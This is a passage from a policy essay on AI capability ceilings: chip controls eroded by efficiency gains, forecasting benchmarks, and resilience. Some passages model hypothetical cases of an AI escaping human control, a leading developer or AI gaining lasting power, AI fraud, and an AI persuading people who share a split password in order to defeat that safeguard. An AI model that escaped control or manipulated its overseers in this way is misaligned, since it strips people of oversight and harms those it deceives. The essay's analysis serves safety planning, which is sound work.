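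If the run still lasts 116 days, the power it needs falls from a gigawatt to about a megawatt after five years, an amount an ordinary warehouse could supply. After ten years it needs about a kilowatt, less than an electric kettle. Chan and colleagues also cite a more recent estimate that software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, the run needs less than a megawatt after little more than three years.

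The shrinkage stops when both software and chips reach their ceilings. Epoch AI's estimate leaves room for the current kind of chip to improve by about two orders of magnitude, which would take 14 years at 40% a year. The table compares this ceiling with higher ones at the same rate of improvement, and treats one megawatt as the smallest site that inspectors can reliably find.

| Room for improvement | Lowest power the run could need | Years until it needs less than a megawatt |
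|---|---|---|
| Chips 2 OOMs, software none | 10 megawatts | Never |
| Chips 2 OOMs, software 3 OOMs | 10 kilowatts | 5 |
| Chips 2 OOMs, software 5 OOMs | 100 watts | 5 |
| Chips 6.5 OOMs, software 12 OOMs | Under a billionth of a watt | 5 |

A hardware ceiling alone would preserve the controls only if software had almost no room to improve. With three orders of magnitude of room, inspections stop working after five years. More room doesn't bring that date forward, but faster progress does. If software improved ten times as fast, the run would need less than a megawatt within eight months. A government therefore needs to estimate the ceiling to decide whether chip controls can be permanent, but if it already regards them as temporary, it needs to know how fast software will improve.

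Controls can fail sooner than this. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia chips not approved for export to China turned up in at least two data centres linked to Megaspeed, a company the United States has since blacklisted. Controls can also last longer, because the shrinkage helps only people who know the better algorithms, and companies might keep those secret. Even when training takes little compute, somebody with few chips can run only a few copies of the resulting AI. And a developer with a hundred times more chips can still build a stronger AI if one is possible.

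Narayanan objects to relying on non-proliferation because it can make shocks more sudden. In the example, only a handful of companies can afford the run for a few years, and the rest of society has little reason to prepare for what it produces. Then thousands of organisations can afford it within a short time. A government that uses chip controls to gain five years would have to spend those years preparing for the controls to fail.

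### How much a failure could cost

The ceiling also affects how much it is worth giving up for safety, because it affects whether people could recover from a failure. Suppose an AI escapes human control, and people get ten separate attempts to regain it and need to succeed only once. Chess ratings can roughly express the gap in ability, with a 400-point lead giving the stronger side odds of ten to one. If the AI is 200 points stronger, people have a 24% chance of winning each attempt and a 94% chance of winning at least one. Their chance of winning at least one falls to about 9% if the gap is 800 points and 1% if it is 1,200.

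Nobody knows how to convert effective compute into rating points for a real conflict. The ten chances would also hardly be independent, because an AI that had won the first contest would probably be in a better position for the second. Still, an accident that might be a serious but recoverable setback under a low ceiling could be permanent under a high one.

Even at the same speed of progress, the ceiling can reverse a decision about slowing down if it affects whether people could recover from losing control. If a year's delay reduces the chance of losing control by one percentage point, it is worthwhile only when losing control would do more than a hundred times as much harm as the delay. A failure that people could put right within months might not meet that test, but a permanent one almost certainly would.

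But once the gap is so large that people would lose nearly every contest, raising the ceiling further hardly matters. At a gap of 1,200 points, the chance of recovery is already only 1%, so doubling the gap to 2,400 can reduce it by at most one percentage point. A planner needs to know whether the ceiling is above the level at which failure becomes permanent, but gains little from knowing how far above.

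How long a gap lasts depends on who is behind. If one developer is two years ahead of its rivals and everyone gains one order of magnitude a year, a ceiling at four orders of magnitude lets the rivals catch up in year six. A ceiling at twenty delays that until year twenty-two, giving the leader far more time to turn its lead into lasting power. Unaided people would never catch up with AI in either case, because their brains don't improve at anything like that rate, so their position depends on whether they have trustworthy AI of their own.

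### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as an incoherent idea. They base their case on the claim that trained people are already near the limit at forecasting political events and at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, no AI could gain a decisive advantage through foresight or manipulation, and governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

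Forecasting has a ceiling. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% will score 0.21 on average, and no intelligence can do better. A forecast of 60% will average 0.22, so perfect knowledge of the odds would improve the score by only 0.01.

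But the odds depend on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks 70% certain from the national polls may look 95% certain to a forecaster who has also read ten thousand local news reports, and the best average score is then below 0.05. People may be near the limit of forecasting accuracy for the information they can absorb, while AI can absorb much more and so has a different limit. Small advantages can also add up over many questions. A gambler who wins 52% of even-money bets has about a 90% chance of being ahead after a thousand of them.

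The best recent test comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares a team of ten professional forecasters with AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better individually than every bot.

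Other results are somewhat better for AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. On 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, and bots held half of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he has changed his view, having written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

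*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) goes further. A start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and Alexander believes him. If the account is accurate, it is hard to explain how an AI no better than people made that much, since other traders could have made the same bets. But founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it, and an AI can make a large profit by finding mispriced bets in small markets without being much better than a professional at forecasting elections.

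Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore survived so far in the comparison that fits it best, a team of trained people against a team of bots. If *AI is Not Normal Technology* counted this prediction among those already falsified, it did so too early. But the result gives little support to a ceiling, because AI would match people at some point whether human ability was the limit or just a level on the way up. The bots' score barely changed between spring and summer 2026, as we would expect near a ceiling, but two seasons are too few to tell. If the bots are clearly ahead after several more seasons, people weren't near the limit.

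Persuasion is harder to test. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot changes someone's opinion, but they can't ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves. The forecasting results don't show how persuasive AI could become either, because the limit on persuasion comes from people's resistance rather than chance events. AI also doesn't have to be unusually persuasive to do damage. If an AI tries a fraud on a million people and it works on one in ten thousand, it will have a hundred victims.

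The limit matters much more for safeguards that depend on a few individuals. If an AI has a 1% chance of persuading each of the five people who share the split password, independently of the others, its chance of winning over at least three is about one in 100,000. That chance rises to nearly 1% if the AI has a 10% chance with each person, and to 50% if it has a 50% chance. No AI, however intelligent, can break the mathematics of the split, so the safeguard's strength depends on how persuasive AI can become.

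### Why human ability may not be special

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, see no reason for AI to stop near human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that once people have automated a task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better than people. In the board game Go, AI spent almost no time at the level of top players. Within a year, it went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

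Go suits AI unusually well. The rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. A forecaster, by contrast, has to wait for next year's election to learn from it. So Go is good evidence that human ability isn't a limit in general, but weaker evidence about tasks with slow or unclear feedback.

A simpler argument doesn't depend on any particular task. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* suggests that if a computer could simulate one human mind, it might also run that mind 64 times as fast, or run tens of thousands of copies at once. Although no single copy would have better judgement than a person, together they could outwork any human organisation, unless the work consisted mostly of waiting for results.

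These arguments make a general ceiling at human level very unlikely. Particular tasks could still have low ceilings, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about forecasting and persuasion depends only on that. But their conclusion that AI will remain controllable depends on low ceilings for every task that could give AI a decisive advantage. AI has already surpassed experts' previous results in parts of mathematics and codebreaking, and an AI that can break into computer systems may not need to persuade anyone.

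The case for resilience no longer depends much on the ceiling. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society, and that resilience is the most neglected defence. They also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with a clear test of success and its results on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected every paper that leading AI agents produced.

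Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience partly because they expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, which is consistent with the shrinking size of the training run needed to build it. If inspectors can keep dangerous AI from spreading for only a few years, hospitals and power companies will have to cope with attacks by it. Offline backups and spare equipment would be useful against an AI moderately better than people at hacking, but they might only delay defeat by one that could anticipate every defence. Kapoor and colleagues include alignment in their portfolio of defences, and the higher the ceiling, the larger its share should be.
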